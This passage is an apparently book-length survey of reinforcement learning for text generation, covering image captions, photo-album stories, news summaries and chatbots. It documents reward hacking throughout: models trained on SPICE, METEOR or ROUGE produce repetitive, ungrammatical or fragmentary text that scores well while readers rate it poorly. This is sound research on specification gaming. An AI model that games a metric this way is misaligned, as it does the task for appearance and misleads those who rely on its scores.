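Across 15 systems from a 2015 competition, plus human captions, SPICE scores correlated at 0.88 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. Anderson and colleagues warned that developers could get high SPICE scores with ungrammatical captions, because SPICE does not measure fluency.

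Liu, Zhu and colleagues soon confirmed this in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016). Like Rennie and colleagues, they used a form of REINFORCE, but estimated the value of each word separately by letting the model complete the caption several times from that point and averaging the scores. With SPICE as the only reward, the model began its caption for a photograph of a fire engine with "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and kept adding buses and streets until the program cut it off at 30 words. For a photograph of a man with a book, it produced a similar chain of laptops and tables.

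Two features of the formula encourage such captions. Merging five human captions produces a long list, so a short caption has low recall even if it is entirely correct. Suppose the list has 20 items. A caption with four correct items and no errors has P = 1 and R = 0.2, which gives a SPICE of 0.33. Adding eight more items, only four of them correct, lowers P to 0.67 but raises R to 0.4, and SPICE rises to 0.5. Repetition also doesn't lower the score, because an item counts once however often the caption mentions it.

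Liu and colleagues distinguished two requirements for a caption score, and the distinction applies to any reward. The score should be high for captions that people like, and people should like the captions that score highly. SPICE met the first requirement but not the second. Its high correlation with human judgement was measured on mostly grammatical captions, written by people or by models not trained on SPICE.

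Their remedy was SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. CIDEr rewards fluent word sequences, and its CIDEr-D version also penalises differences in length. If the reference had ten words, that penalty alone would reduce a 30-word caption's score to 0.4 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The caption for the fire engine became "a red fire truck is on a city street".

They then asked people to rate captions for 492 photographs as bad, okay, good or excellent. Raters judged 38 per cent of the maximum-likelihood model's captions better than bad. The share was significantly higher for the model trained on SPIDEr and for the one trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. The SPIDEr model beat the mixture model by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014), although the mixture model did better on all the standard scores. Google's raters, by contrast, had found no benefit from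 training on a reward. The captions were still far from human quality, since raters judged 87 per cent of a sample of human captions better than bad.

*Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reported that CIDEr and SPIDEr were the best rewards overall, but that training with SPIDEr took longer because SPICE is slow to compute.

### Stories made of function words

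Different people's captions for the same picture tend to mention the same objects. There is much less agreement when people write a short story about five photographs from an album, the task Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used in *No Metrics Are Perfect*. Each album came with five human stories, which could differ in plot, mood and characters. The researchers first trained a model by maximum likelihood with scheduled sampling, then trained it further on one overlap score at a time. In the table, BLEU-1 counts only single words, and BLEU-4 is the usual BLEU.

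| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

The model trained on METEOR wrote stories that opened with "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and closed with "The, and it were to be the". METEOR gives credit for matching single words and emphasizes recall, so a story can score higher by including many words like "the", "to" and "were", which occur in almost any story. The penalty for scattered matches was evidently too weak to prevent this. The two BLEU columns fit this explanation, because single-word matches increased while longer matches became much rarer.

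Training on ROUGE-L produced even less readable text, which repeated "we the was a . and to the ." several times. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a string of common words can match a human story without sharing any phrases with it.

Training on METEOR raised that score by 5.4 points for stories, compared with 1.8 in Rennie and colleagues' captioning test. A likely reason is that reference stories have fewer words in common than reference captions. Five captions of a fire engine share the words "fire" and "truck", so naming the right object raises the score, but five stories about the same album may share little except function words, so using those is the safest way to raise it.

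BLEU and CIDEr failed in the opposite way, giving almost no reward to sensible stories. A coherent account of a good restaurant meal shared no three-word sequence with a human story about the same photographs, so its BLEU-3 score, which counts matching sequences of up to three words, was close to zero. Many stories scored near zero this way, which left little information for training the model to produce better ones.

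Wang and colleagues also showed judges a generated story next to a human one, using 150 stories with five judges each, and asked which was human. The judges chose the generated story 22.4 per cent of the time when it came from the maximum-likelihood model and 23.4 per cent when it came from the model trained on BLEU. The figure fell to 13.8 per cent for the model trained on CIDEr, although its automatic scores had barely changed.

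Their own method replaced the overlap score with a second network that learned to give human stories higher rewards than generated ones. METEOR rose only from 34.8 to 35.0, but the judges mistook the generated story for the human one 38.4 per cent of the time.

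## News summaries trained on ROUGE

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) applied self-critical training, the captioning method that uses the model's own greedy output as the baseline, to news summaries. These were several sentences long, whereas a caption or headline is usually one. The main test was on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with summaries assembled from the bullet points that the two outlets published alongside them. It has 287,113 training articles. After truncation, the articles averaged 632 tokens and the summaries 53.

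### Repeated phrases and the trigram ban

Networks that could write headlines tended to repeat phrases in longer summaries. Paulus and colleagues changed the network in two ways to reduce this repetition. It gives less weight to words in the article that it has already weighted heavily, and it also draws on the summary it has written so far.

They added a rule that applies only after training. Human summaries in the collection almost never repeat a three-word sequence, or trigram, so during beam search the program gives a probability of zero to any word that would complete a repeated trigram. If a summary already contains "denied his 100th" and the network writes "denied his" again, it cannot choose "100th" next. The rule blocks repetition in the output without teaching the network to avoid it, but other summarisation researchers soon adopted it because it was so simple.

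### Keeping some of the likelihood loss

Paulus and colleagues rewarded the model with the F-score of ROUGE-L, which allows gaps between matching words. MIXER's reward for headlines had measured only recall, but the F-score combines recall with precision, so unmatched words in the summary lower it. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, but the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

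Paulus and colleagues expected that a model could raise ROUGE without writing more readable summaries. They therefore trained one version on the reward alone and another on a mixed loss:

L = γ L(reward) + (1 − γ) L(likelihood), with γ = 0.9984

The second term is the maximum-likelihood loss on the human summary, which they thought was a better guide to readability than word overlap.

The likelihood term has very little weight. If ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, the human summary gets the same weight as a sampled summary that scores 0.0016 above the baseline. A sample that scores 0.05 above it gets about 31 times that weight. Google's translator used a similar mixture but gave the human text about ten times as much weight. Such a small term can still matter, probably in part because it always pushes the model towards human wording, whereas sampled summaries score sometimes above the baseline and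 sometimes below it. Where a choice of words hardly affects ROUGE-L, the pushes from the reward largely cancel, and the likelihood term can determine which words the model learns to use.

### The best ROUGE-L and the worst readability

Both versions started from a model trained by maximum likelihood. For the human evaluation, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the summaries of each of 100 test articles from 1 to 10. They did not know which model had produced each summary.

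| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but its summaries were by far the least readable. Raters also thought that they captured the important parts of the article less well. The mixed model had the best ratings, though it kept less than half of the gain in ROUGE-L.

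The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and higher-quality summaries in human evaluation. The score is from the reward-only model, but the human evaluation result holds only for the mixed model, whose ROUGE-1 score was 39.87.

Paulus and colleagues did not report margins of error. In a later evaluation with the same number of summaries and raters, described below, the margins were a little under 0.2. If these ratings varied as much, the reward-only model's loss of 2.58 points in readability is far too large to be due to chance, but the mixed model's gain of 0.28 is close to the smallest difference such a test can detect.

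The problem was partly visible in the ROUGE-2 scores, even without human ratings. The reward-only model gained 3.59 points of ROUGE-L and the mixed model 1.41, yet they gained almost the same amount in ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. The reward-only model's extra matches were evidently scattered words rather than phrases. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, the two models had similar ROUGE-1 scores (47.22 and 47.03, up from 44.26), but Paulus and colleagues did not have people rate those summaries.

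### Why fragments scored well

Raters most often found the reward-only summaries hard to read because they ended in short, broken sentences. One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The model's summary began with two sound sentences, then continued "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." It went on to "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood model's scored 41.58 and the mixed model's scored 44.00.

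According to one sentence of the human summary, "Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of" his Mercedes team-mate, Nico Rosberg, "at every race this season". The usual form of ROUGE-L for long summaries compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the output and combines the matching words. Three separate fragments of the output, "Lewis Hamilton has", "has out-qualified" and "finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at", together match ten of the reference sentence's 17 words. "The race" and the lone "And" add two more. ROUGE-L counts these matches even though the fragments attribute Hamilton's results to Button, who never started the race.

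The precision term in the F-score only weakly discourages padding. If a summary of n words has m matches with a reference of r words, F = 2m / (n + r). Adding one word raises the expected score if that word's chance of matching is greater than m / (n + r), which is half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, any word with a better than 20 per cent chance of matching raises the expected score, and a stray "in" or "and" can easily meet that threshold. The trigram ban does not stop a summary from ending in such fragments, because they need not repeat any three-word sequence.

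The mixed loss does not remove this incentive. A fragment that matches the reference still gets the same ROUGE-L score, and the likelihood term only lowers the chance that the model writes it. Other researchers tried to change what the reward measured.

### Rewards for key phrases, entailment and new wording

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, changed the reward in two ways. ROUGE-L gives "the" the same weight as a name, so their saliency reward weights each word by the probability that it belongs to a key phrase. These probabilities came from a network trained on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers people had marked in Wikipedia passages. Their entailment reward used a second network to estimate whether each generated sentence follows logically from the human summary.

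Very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores because a sentence that states little is easy to support. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the score by the length of the output divided by the length of the reference. As written, this formula has no upper limit, so it favours summaries longer than the reference. Training on entailment with this correction raised METEOR, which emphasises recall, from 18.27 to 20.15, but raised ROUGE-1 only from 39.41 to 39.53. Longer summaries would produce this pattern, but the paper does not report their lengths.

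Training with the saliency reward also improved the summaries on a measure other than the reward itself. The news articles in the collection come with fill-in-the-blank questions, and Pasunuru and Bansal treated the answers as a separate list of important words. The summaries contained 59.4 per cent of these words with the likelihood model, 60.7 per cent with plain ROUGE-L as the reward, and 64.7 per cent with the saliency reward.

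They combined the rewards by alternating between them from one small batch of articles to the next, which avoided having to choose weights. The combined model reached a ROUGE-1 of 40.43. Mechanical Turk workers compared its summaries of 100 articles with those of an earlier system by See and colleagues, a pointer-generator that can copy words from the article and was trained by maximum likelihood. The workers preferred the combined model's summaries for relevance in 55 cases and the pointer-generator's in 34. For readability, the count was 54 to 33. The result is moderately good evidence for the whole system, but nobody compared it with a model trained on plain ROUGE-L, so the ratings do not show what the new rewards contributed.

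Pasunuru and Bansal's rewards corrected part of what ROUGE-L measures, but they also still relied on the mixed loss, with γ between 0.9985 and 0.9999 for every reward, to keep the summaries readable. The entailment judgements were another weak point. The network classified 74.5 per cent of standard test pairs correctly, but *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, 2019) found that such off-the-shelf models did not yet work well enough to pick out factual errors in summaries.

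Summarisers of this period copied long passages from the article. To counter this, Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, rewarded new wording. The reward was 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times a novelty score, the share of the summary's trigrams that do not occur in the article, again corrected for length. They kept the trigram ban and the γ of 0.9984, and added a separate language model to help with phrasing. In the model's summaries, 37.5 per cent of trigrams were new, compared with 21.5 per cent for Paulus and colleagues' mixed model and 71.6 per cent for human summaries. Raters scored the model's readability at 6.35 ± 0.19, below the pointer-generator's 6.76. The novelty score rewards invented content as well as paraphrase, because both can produce trigrams that do not occur in the article.

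### Choosing sentences by reward

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, kept ROUGE as the reward but did not let it affect the wording. In their system, one network selects sentences from the article, and a second rewrites each one more concisely.

Chen and Bansal first trained both the selector and the rewriter by maximum likelihood. The dataset doesn't mark which article sentences a summary draws on, so they paired each summary sentence with the article sentence that had the highest ROUGE-L recall against it. The selector learned to choose those article sentences, and the rewriter learned to turn them into the summary sentences. Chen and Bansal then fixed the rewriter's weights and trained only the selector by reinforcement learning. The rewriter shortened each sentence the selector chose, and the selector's reward was the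 ROUGE-L score of the result against the corresponding sentence in the human summary. The reward for choosing to stop was the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary, and the reward for any sentence chosen beyond the number in the human summary was zero.

Reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04, and a final step that removed repeated phrases raised it to 40.88. Three workers compared each of 100 summaries with the pointer-generator's. They preferred the new system's summary for relevance in 137 judgements and the pointer-generator's in 120. For readability, the counts were 133 and 128. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The readability result still matters because it shows that training on ROUGE produced summaries about as readable as those from a model trained without it.

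This remedy confines ROUGE's influence to the choice of sentences. The selector can still choose badly, but it cannot learn to write "In. . . And." to collect matches. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) replaced ROUGE in the same system with a reward learned from human ratings. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles and clearly preferred the new version, although its ROUGE scores were lower. The number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two.

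### Rewarding answerable questions

A useful summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a reward. A program removes a name from a sentence of the article to make a fill-in-the-blank question, and a question-answering network looks for the missing name in the summary. Two scores, neither of which requires a human-written summary, measure how closely the network's answer matches the name and how much probability it gives to the correct answer.

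They chose the weights by fitting a regression to the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected, much as the designers of PARADISE had fitted a formula to callers' ratings:

reward = 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × answer probability + 0.64 × answer match

Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 new articles from several models, all built on the same likelihood-trained baseline.

| Reward added to the baseline | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
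|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| The three scores, equal weights | 43.36 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| The three scores, fitted weights | 42.71 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus test articles without summaries | 42.74 | 37.96 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

The ROUGE-L result repeats the 2017 failure on a different network, with a larger fall in readability. Summaries often began sensibly but became meaningless. Scialom and colleagues described all their reward training as mixed with the likelihood loss, but gave the value of γ only for the question-answering rewards. If the ROUGE-L run used the earlier value of 0.9984, the mixture that had kept the earlier network's summaries readable did not work on this one.

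Question-answering rewards made summaries more relevant but not more readable. With the fitted weights, readability stayed close to the baseline's. With equal weights, which give ROUGE-L more weight, it fell by more than a point. Raters saw a clear difference in readability between the two models, yet the formula, fitted to a few dozen rated articles, gives them almost identical average scores, 136.40 and 136.43.

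Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for these rewards. Because γ multiplies the reward term in their equation, lowering it from 0.9984 to 0.5 makes the relative weight of the likelihood loss about 600 times larger, assuming that the rewards are on similar scales. They interpreted the lower value the opposite way, as evidence that a better reward needs less help from the likelihood loss. Some of the readability they credited to the new reward may instead come from the much greater weight on matching human wording.

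### Expert ratings of the same systems

Most of these evaluations relied on crowd workers. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had both crowd workers and three people who had written research on summarisation rate many systems' summaries of the same 100 articles. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was close to zero. Crowd workers tended to give a summary similar marks for every quality, while the experts distinguished factual errors from clumsy writing. This weakens the evidence from the small preferences reported above, but not from a drop in ratings as large as the one for the ROUGE-trained models.

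The experts' ratings, from 1 to 5, include three of the systems trained with rewards:

| Summaries | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Human reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Pointer-generator (no reward) | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
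| Chen and Bansal | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Kryściński and colleagues | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

Pasunuru and Bansal's system did slightly better than the pointer-generator on all four qualities, which supports the crowd workers' preference for it. Chen and Bansal's was almost as fluent as the pointer-generator, but its sentences fitted together much less well. This could be because its selector was rewarded for each sentence separately, or because its rewriter worked on each sentence without access to the others. The system rewarded for new wording was rated lowest of all the summarisers on every quality, including factual consistency.

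Human references scored lower than the article's opening sentences partly because they were bullet points joined together, sometimes with links or teasers for other stories. A model trained to match them, by likelihood or by ROUGE, therefore learned from flawed examples. ROUGE-L was also a poor choice among the overlap scores. Across the rated systems, its rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.24 for relevance, compared with 0.41 for ROUGE-1, and only 0.07 for coherence. A question-answering score like the one Scialom and colleagues had used was about as weak on relevance (0.22) and coherence (0.12), but its correlation with factual consistency was much higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.15 for ROUGE-L.

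## Chatbots trained on designed rewards and learned judges

Two good replies to the same remark may not share a single word. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), a friend suggests seeing a movie and the human reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active". A program's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", makes just as much sense but has a BLEU score of 0. For summaries, overlap with a human version is at least weak evidence of quality, because two summaries of the same article usually mention the same people and events. Chatbots built for open conversation also had no task to complete, so their developers could not use the success measures used for telephone systems.

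### Overlap scores and human ratings of replies

To test the overlap scores, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one picked at random, two retrieved from existing text by programs, one generated by a network and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and each automatic score. BLEU-2 counts matching single words and two-word sequences, and the word-vector score compares the average meaning of the words in the two replies.

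| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores correlated with the ratings on Ubuntu to a statistically significant degree. The Twitter figure for BLEU-4 is misleadingly high, because only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth. The rest of the ranking came from smoothing, which gave replies tiny scores for shorter matches. Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" lowered BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter from 0.36 to 0.20, so part of the agreement had come from words that carry little meaning.

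The test was small, with 100 replies from each source and one reference per conversation. But it measured agreement with the raters on single replies, the kind of agreement a reward needs. The raters also agreed with one another far too well for disagreement among them to explain the weak correlations.

### Why likelihood training produced "I don't know"

Developers had no usable score for chatbots' replies, so they trained them by maximum likelihood on large collections of dialogue. These chatbots tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, attributed this to such replies being common in the training data and fitting almost any message.

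Suppose 4 per cent of people answer a question with "I don't know", and the other 96 per cent give hundreds of different answers, each given by at most 1 per cent. Even a model that has learned these shares perfectly gives "I don't know" the highest probability, so a search for the most probable reply will return it, although nearly everyone the model learned from said something more interesting.

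An earlier remedy was to generate many candidate replies and rank them by mutual information, computed here as the log-probability of the reply given the message plus the log-probability of the message given the reply. A second network, trained to predict messages from replies, provides the second term. "I don't know" falls in the ranking because it could follow so many messages that no particular message is likely given that reply.

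This ranking applies to one reply at a time, and conversations could still get stuck. When Li and colleagues let two copies of a mutual-information model talk to each other, in one conversation the copies ended up repeating "See you later" endlessly. In another, one copy said it was 16, the other asked "16?", and the two then told each other indefinitely that they didn't know what they were talking about.

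### Three rewards for a reply

Li and colleagues therefore wrote a reward that takes account of what might come next. Let a be the new reply, q the other speaker's last turn, and p the speaker's own turn before that. The first term measures how easy the reply is to answer:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log P(s | a)

The sum runs over eight dull responses s, such as "I have no idea", and Nₛ is the number of words in each. A reply gets a higher reward if dull responses are less likely to follow it. For example, r₁ is 1.61 if the dull responses have a typical probability of 0.2 per word after the reply, and 3.00 if that probability is 0.05.

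The second term measures new information:

r₂ = −log cos(h(p), h(a))

Here h is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a sentence, and the cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional. A speaker who repeats a turn exactly therefore gets a reward of 0, and saying something different raises the reward.

The third term, coherence, is the mutual-information score, adjusted for length:

r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log P(a | p, q) + (1/N_q) log P_back(q | a)

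The total reward is 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃. The probabilities come from likelihood-trained networks that are separate from the policy, so the policy cannot raise its reward by changing them.

Each term alone would reward some bad replies, which another term is meant to penalize. The first example below is invented, and the other two come from the conversations that got stuck.

| Speaker's last turn, then the other's | Bad reply | Term that favours it | Term meant to count against it |
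|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel ill", then "Shall I call a doctor?" | "Good evening, officer" | Ease of answering: people answer a greeting with a greeting, not with "I have no idea" | Coherence: neither the question nor the reply makes the other likely |
| "I'm 16", then "16?" | "I don't know what you are talking about" | New information: it has little in common with "I'm 16" | Ease of answering: it tends to draw another dull response |
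| "See you later", then "See you later" | "See you later" | Coherence: each farewell makes the other likely | New information: an exact repeat earns 0 |

The protection against repetition is weak. A reply with a cosine of 0.3 gets 1.20 for new information, which is only 0.30 after weighting. An exact repeat that is equally easy to answer still gets a higher total if its coherence score is more than 0.60 higher. The formula can also reward novelty too much. Because r₂ grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero, an abrupt change of subject can make up for part of the reward it loses on coherence. Li and colleagues found that their model sometimes started a less relevant topic, and they described a trade-off between relevance and repetition.

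The three terms do not penalize a longer loop, because the reward compares only neighbouring turns. In one simulated conversation, a speaker asked "How old are you?", the other answered "Twelve. What's your name?", and the first replied "Daniel". The second then asked how old the first was, and the exchange repeated with the roles reversed. Every line is easy to answer, fits the line before it and differs from the same speaker's previous turn.

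### Training on simulated conversations

Li and colleagues started with a model trained by maximum likelihood on about 80 million pairs of film subtitles. They first trained it further with REINFORCE, using mutual information as the reward. They followed MIXER's schedule, which applies the reward first to the end of each text and gradually extends it backwards. They then ran conversations between two copies of the model, opening them with 800,000 subtitles chosen from 10 million as the least likely to draw the response "I don't know what you are talking about".

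The program generated five candidate replies at each turn and scored them with the three-part reward. REINFORCE then made each reply more or less likely according to the total reward of the conversation, so a reply's effect on later turns also counted. Simulations began at two turns and grew to at most five. Five candidates per turn already allow 3,125 different five-turn conversations, and exploring longer ones would have taken Li and colleagues too much computation.

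They tested the result on 1,000 new opening messages. A simulated conversation counted as over when a speaker produced one of eight dull phrases or repeated more than 80 per cent of the words in its previous turn. They measured diversity as the number of different words or word pairs divided by the total number of words generated.

| Measure | Likelihood | Mutual information | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
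| Turns before the conversation ended | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Diversity of words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Diversity of word pairs | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

Length overlaps heavily with the reward, since both depend on avoiding dull phrases and repetition. Diversity is a more independent check. Li and colleagues also paid crowd workers to compare the new model with the mutual-information model. Three workers judged each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations.

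| Question | Three rewards preferred | Mutual information preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which whole conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The reward hardly improved single replies but greatly improved whole conversations, as its designers intended. However, both speakers in these conversations were copies of the same model. The judges read transcripts in which the older model tended to get stuck in loops, and nobody tested whether a person would enjoy talking to either model.

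The new model also tended to end its turns with a question. It replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?" when asked its age, which keeps the conversation going. When asked for its full name, it said only "What's yours?", which is easy to answer but avoids the question. Li and colleagues wrote that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that ideally people would provide the rewards.

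### A classifier as the reward

Liu and colleagues had suggested replacing word overlap with scores from a model trained to tell human replies from machine replies, or from one trained on human ratings. Researchers used both kinds of score as rewards.

The first kind builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method from image generation. One network, the generator, produces examples, and a second, the classifier, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce examples that the classifier takes for real. With images, the classifier's gradient shows the generator how to adjust each pixel slightly. Words cannot change slightly, so Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, used REINFORCE instead. The reward for a text y is D(y), the classifier's probability that a person wrote it, and the classifier trains to lower

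−log D(human text) − log(1 − D(generated text))

This reward changes during training, unlike BLEU or a hand-written formula. If the generator overuses a phrase, the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of machine text and stop rewarding it.

Because the classifier scores only finished texts, SeqGAN estimates the value of each word from the scores of several sampled completions, as the SPIDEr captioner did. The generator and classifier are both pretrained, the generator by maximum likelihood, and then trained alternately.

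Yu and colleagues trained one version of SeqGAN on 16,394 classical Chinese poems and asked 70 experts to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. The experts attributed 60 per cent of the real poems to people, compared with 54 per cent of SeqGAN's and 42 per cent of those from a likelihood-trained model. Each model supplied only 20 of the poems.

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to conversation a few months later. Its classifier takes the two previous turns as input along with the reply. Training worked slightly better when each word had its own reward. If the model answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", the "I" then need not be penalized, since "I am John" begins the same way.

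### Why adversarial training broke down

Both teams found the training unstable. In SeqGAN, stability depended most on the balance between the generator and the classifier. If the generator trained for many steps between the classifier's updates, the classifier fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was steadier when the classifier was trained more and given newly generated text more often.

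A classifier that is too accurate also causes problems. In the dialogue experiments, the generator's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours, even though it had started from a trained model. Li and colleagues explained that if the generator gets worse by accident, the classifier recognises all its replies as machine-generated. If every sampled reply then scores about 0.01, the baseline soon predicts 0.01 too, and the difference between reward and baseline is close to zero. The generator then gets almost no information about which replies are better, and it is very unlikely to produce a good one by chance.

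To solve this, they also gave the generator human replies, each with a reward of 1. This amounts to maximum-likelihood training, so the generator alternated between learning from the classifier's reward and imitating human replies. Google's translator and the news summarisers had also kept some likelihood training alongside their rewards.

Crowd workers preferred the resulting chatbot's single replies in 62 per cent of cases and the older mutual-information model's in 18 per cent. For whole simulated conversations, the figures were 72 and 10 per cent. The three-part reward had improved only whole conversations, so the gain on single replies is good evidence for the learned reward. The same method did not clearly improve translation. Li and colleagues suspected that it helps most when many different outputs are acceptable.

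They also trained a separate classifier to evaluate finished models, and its results show that replies can pass as human and still be badly written. The classifier mistook 9.8 per cent of the best adversarial model's replies for human ones, compared with 4.9 per cent for the likelihood-trained model with greedy decoding. When the likelihood-trained model drew its words by random sampling, the figure rose to 37.2 per cent, but the sampled replies were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical. One read "objects pick objects up objects objects". In a second check, the sampled replies were also harder to distinguish from random human sentences. A classifier could do so 68 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the adversarial model's replies.

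### Lowering the temperature instead

A setting called temperature, written α, adjusts text generation between greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. The model divides its internal scores by α before converting them into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/α and rescaling. At α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As α approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature makes text safer but less varied, and requires no further training.

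Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, suspected that adversarial training had mostly done the same thing with much more effort. A generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as its adversarial training began. Most published tests measured only quality, so they did not penalise the loss of variety.

One of these tests came from SeqGAN, for which Yu and colleagues defined an artificial language with a randomly weighted network and measured how improbable a generator's output was under that network (lower is better). In published results, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best adversarial system 6.91. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature, 5.50 at α = 0.4 and 4.58 at α = 0.001. At the lowest setting it produces practically the same sequence every time, so a model can beat the others on this test by repeating one sentence.

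Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. For news text, they measured quality by BLEU against real news, and repetitiveness by Self-BLEU, the overlap among a model's own sentences. With matches of up to five words, LeakGAN, an elaborate successor to SeqGAN, had a BLEU of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU of 0.51. A likelihood-trained model at α = 0.8 did better on both measures, with a BLEU of 0.32 and a Self-BLEU of 0.41. Across the whole range of temperatures, no adversarial system that used reinforcement learning beat the likelihood-trained model. One method without reinforcement learning matched it on the artificial language but not on news.

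Caccia and colleagues built their adversarial system from the best published ideas and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the likelihood-trained model. The best versions had long likelihood training and very small adversarial updates, so adversarial training had changed them least. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias, the problem these methods were originally meant to fix, did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training.

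They acknowledged that their quality measure was weak. When they set the temperature so that the model's BLEU matched that of real news, its sentences still made little sense. They also tested free-standing text rather than replies, so their results do not overturn the crowd workers' preference for the adversarial chatbot. But that chatbot's rivals had used greedy decoding, beam search or ordinary sampling, and Li and colleagues reported no result for a lower temperature, which might have provided part of the chatbot's advantage without a classifier. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later presented a system that greatly narrowed the gap with likelihood training. It was slightly better than likelihood training at keeping a text consistent overall, but worse at local consistency.

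### MILABOT and the Alexa Prize

The other kind of learned score that Liu and colleagues had suggested was a model trained on human ratings. Two of them, Iulian Serban and Joelle Pineau, helped to build one for MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for spoken chatbots. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT's 22 components, which included templates, search programs and neural generators. Most of them proposed a reply at each turn, and reinforcement learning affected only the choice among these candidates. When a user said "I have two rabbits", the candidates included a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits" and "bye doggie".

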